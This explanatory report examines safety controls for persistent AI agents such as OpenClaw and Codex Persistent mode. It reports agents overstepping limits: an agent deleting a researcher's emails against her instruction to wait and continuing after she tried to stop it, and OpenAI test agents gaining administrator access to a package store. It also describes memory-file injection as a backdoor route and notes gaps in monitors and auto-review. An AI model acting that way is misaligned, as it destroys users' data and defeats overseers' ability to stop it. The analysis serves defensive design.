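*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) argues that such agents are insecure by default because a single loop combines untrusted input, independent action, add-ons and privileged access to the computer. A chatbot that reads a malicious web page may give a bad answer, but OpenClaw can run a command. An attacker's instruction that gets into a memory file can also influence the agent again weeks later. HiddenLayer lists this among the ways to plant a lasting back door.

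### OpenClaw's ties to OpenAI

Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026 to work on personal agents. OpenClaw remained open source under an independent foundation, so it did not become an OpenAI product. By April, OpenAI was preparing a section of ChatGPT for agents that run continuously, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI develops platform for always-on Agents on ChatGPT* (2026).

The two projects are still closely linked. On 29 September the foundation announced OpenClaw Enterprise, a version for organisations. Lin (2026) explains in *OpenClaw Enterprise* that OpenAI started the project and donated it to the foundation, and that Red Hat and Nvidia helped develop it further. Most organisations' IT departments ban agents like OpenClaw, and the new version is meant to persuade them to allow it. In September it was ready only for internal trials, with a 1.0 release planned for later in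 the year.

OpenAI was one of the companies trying OpenClaw, and already ran OpenClaw agents with access to all its code. An employee, RJ Marsan, praised an internal agent called Androidclaw. After an alert about a broken build, the agent finds the change responsible and can fix it. It can also investigate a vague complaint about glitchy streaming, write a fix, attach a video as evidence and merge it into the shared code.

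Marsan's account is a testimonial in a product announcement, so it describes the agent's best work. Even so, Androidclaw has more freedom than the Persistent-mode template would give Codex by default, because Androidclaw can merge code into a system that other people share.

### How an agent deleted a researcher's email

The best-known OpenClaw accident happened to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yue asked the agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. When Yue connected it to her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails.

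The main inbox was much larger, and the session history outgrew the model's context window. OpenClaw compacted the history and lost the instruction to wait, according to Yue's account in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*. A rough calculation shows why the problem didn't appear in the trial. If each email takes 500 tokens and the context window holds 200,000, the agent can read fewer than 400 emails before it has to compact. A test inbox with 50 emails would never trigger compaction, however long the trial lasted.

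Someone on X suggested that the agent had other instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted every such line she could find but might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A Codex user couldn't easily delete such instructions, because they would be part of Persistent mode itself.

Yue saw what was happening and tried to stop the agent from her phone but couldn't. She ran to the Mac mini that was hosting it and ended the program there. ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails* reproduces a post in which she compared that dash to "defusing a bomb".

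It is not clear why stopping the agent by phone failed. A stop order sent by chat works only if the model receives and follows it, and if the harness holds new messages until the current turn ends, the order arrives after the damage is done. Ending the program works whether or not the model has read the order, but the user has to be awake and near the computer to do it.

Accounts of the damage vary. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent "tried to delete" the emails, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds. In March, the researcher Kate Crawford told an audience at Mobile World Congress in Barcelona that the agent had deleted the "entire inbox" (Fortune, 2026). All of these accounts go back to Yue's posts, and the figure of about 200 is the most specific.

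If Yue's explanation is right, the deletions began because her earlier instruction was no longer in the text the model was reading, not because a rogue agent ignored its orders, as some headlines describe it. Later experiments on compaction reproduced this failure. But the lost instruction can't explain why the agent kept going after she told it to stop.

### OpenAI's five protections

OpenAI explains how it runs agents of this kind in *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI*, which it had published by November 2026. The summary lists five protections: trusted control-plane services, Codex sandboxing, auto-review, agent identity and observability. Yue's inbox is a useful case for judging what each would add.

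**Trusted control-plane services** are the programs that start and stop agents and set their permissions. They run outside the agent's reach because an agent that can act freely on its own machine could otherwise loosen its restrictions, read stored passwords or restart itself after someone had stopped it. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes a similar split in a product for developers, where OpenAI runs the harness and sends each command to a separate sandbox. The split also has to hold in practice. In July, OpenAI's test agents gained administrator access to a package store they were supposed to use only for downloads.

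This would probably have helped Yue more than the other four. A separate service could have held the email password and let the agent read and label messages but not delete them. Losing the instruction would then have done no harm, and she could have stopped the agent from her phone without relying on the model to follow instructions.

**Codex sandboxing** protects against an agent that deletes the wrong folder or uploads private files. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works on Mac, Linux and Windows. Sandboxing would have done little to protect Yue's emails, which were in an online account she had deliberately connected.

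Auto-review handles approval requests when nobody is there to answer them. By April, according to Trębacz and colleagues, it had already made OpenAI more confident about long unattended tasks. In Yue's case, a reviewer could have checked the deletions against her instruction to wait if it still had her original message. A reviewer that read only the compacted history would have been missing that instruction, just as the agent was.

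Auto-review is also the only one of the five with published test results directly about overstepping. In the synthetic tests described earlier, it missed about one in ten overeager actions, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

**Agent identity** means that each agent has its own account instead of using an employee's. An incident at OpenAI shows the risk of giving an agent an employee's access. Researchers at the security startup Hacktron combined two software flaws to take over OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that they then reached the company's main internal code repository through one employee's Codex environment. The attack took less than 72 hours. The researchers stopped after opening one harmless pull request, but believed they could also have reached services such as Slack and email.

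A separate account could have limited what the intruders reached through Codex, though it wouldn't have prevented the takeover. An agent that fixes one app doesn't need access to everything its owner can open. A separate account also lets the company block a misbehaving agent without locking out an employee, and see afterwards which of the two made a change. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Is Going Enterprise (RFC 27) + Redis Agent File System* (2026) summarises a design for OpenClaw Enterprise that separates an agent's identity from that of the person who deploys it.

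**Observability** means keeping records detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did and why. KiK writes in *OpenAI's Codex Safety Post Is Really a Product Spec* that an earlier OpenAI post on Codex described records of this kind. Such records help people notice when individually acceptable actions add up to harm, and find the cause after an accident. They prevent harm only if a person or a monitor reads them in time. They also need to be stored away from the systems the agents use. When OpenAI rebuilt its crashed package store in July, it erased the agents' message board, which held some of the evidence.

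Neither OpenAI's summary nor Lin's announcement gives results for the five protections together, such as the number of agents, the number of serious incidents or the share of harmful actions that got through. The design is sensible and addresses real failures, several of them OpenAI's own, but people outside the company still don't know how well it works on persistent agents.

### Dots and their rivals

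Dots, OpenAI's commercial always-on agents, have some of the same protections. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that auto-review checks actions that could affect a user's accounts, and that a monitoring system can pause or stop a dot. When a dot has no assigned task and looks for ways to help, its connections to the user's apps are read-only, so it can't send a message or change anything.

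Persistent mode's template has no such rule. OpenAI could add one that applies only while Codex looks for follow-ups, which would be less restrictive than keeping the whole session in read-only mode.

In August, *Codex CLI's Persistent Mode* reported that Microsoft and Meta were also developing always-on agents. Meta released its personal agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September. Muse runs on its own computer in the cloud, like a dot, and is mostly free. Microsoft, which is both a partner and a competitor of OpenAI, was working with it by late September to let companies manage OpenAI's specialist agents, which have their own credentials for a single job, through Microsoft's Agent 365 controls. Anthropic competes with Codex through its coding agent, Claude Code, but its position in always-on assistants in late 2026 is harder to establish.

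### The same agent on one person's laptop

A lone developer using Persistent mode would have some of OpenAI's protections but would have to set up the rest. The left column below is based on OpenAI's brief description, so some details are inferred.

| | OpenAI's internal agents | One developer's laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions and passwords | Managed by services outside the agent's reach | Usually on the same machine as the agent |
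| Sandbox | Codex's | Codex's, unless the developer turns it off |
| A permission request at 3 a.m. | Auto-review | Auto-review if the developer has chosen it; otherwise the agent waits |
| Account | The agent's own | Usually the developer's |
| Records | Kept for the company to inspect | A session history that the developer may never read |
| Reach of a bad change | Potentially the code of a whole company | Mostly one person's files and projects |

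In the last row, the laptop has the advantage. A faulty repair that Androidclaw merges could disrupt many engineers' work, while the developer can often undo a mistake on the laptop by restoring yesterday's version and lose only a morning's work. The laptop no longer has this advantage if it holds the password to a live product's database, as Bruno Lemos found in July.

OpenAI's advantage in staff is also smaller than it looks. A company can have people on duty at night, but when OpenAI employees found the test agents' message board on 27 June, they let the evaluation continue. The developer at least knows what the agent was supposed to do. *Codex CLI's Persistent Mode* adds that the public code lets developers inspect and control the agent in ways a fully managed cloud service may not.

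The largest gap is probably identity, and a developer can easily close much of it. A customer of the password manager 1Password first installed OpenClaw on a main laptop and was alarmed by how much it could access. The customer then moved it to a separate Mac mini and gave it its own email address and 1Password account, as if it were a new employee. For Codex, the equivalent would be a separate user account on the laptop and a GitHub login that can upload changes to one project but can't merge them.

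Stopping the agent remotely is harder to arrange. OpenAI can presumably end an agent's run through its control services and then block its account, but the developer has to either get to the laptop or have a connection to it that doesn't depend on the model reading a message. The developer would be wise to test that connection from another room, on a harmless job, before leaving the agent running overnight.
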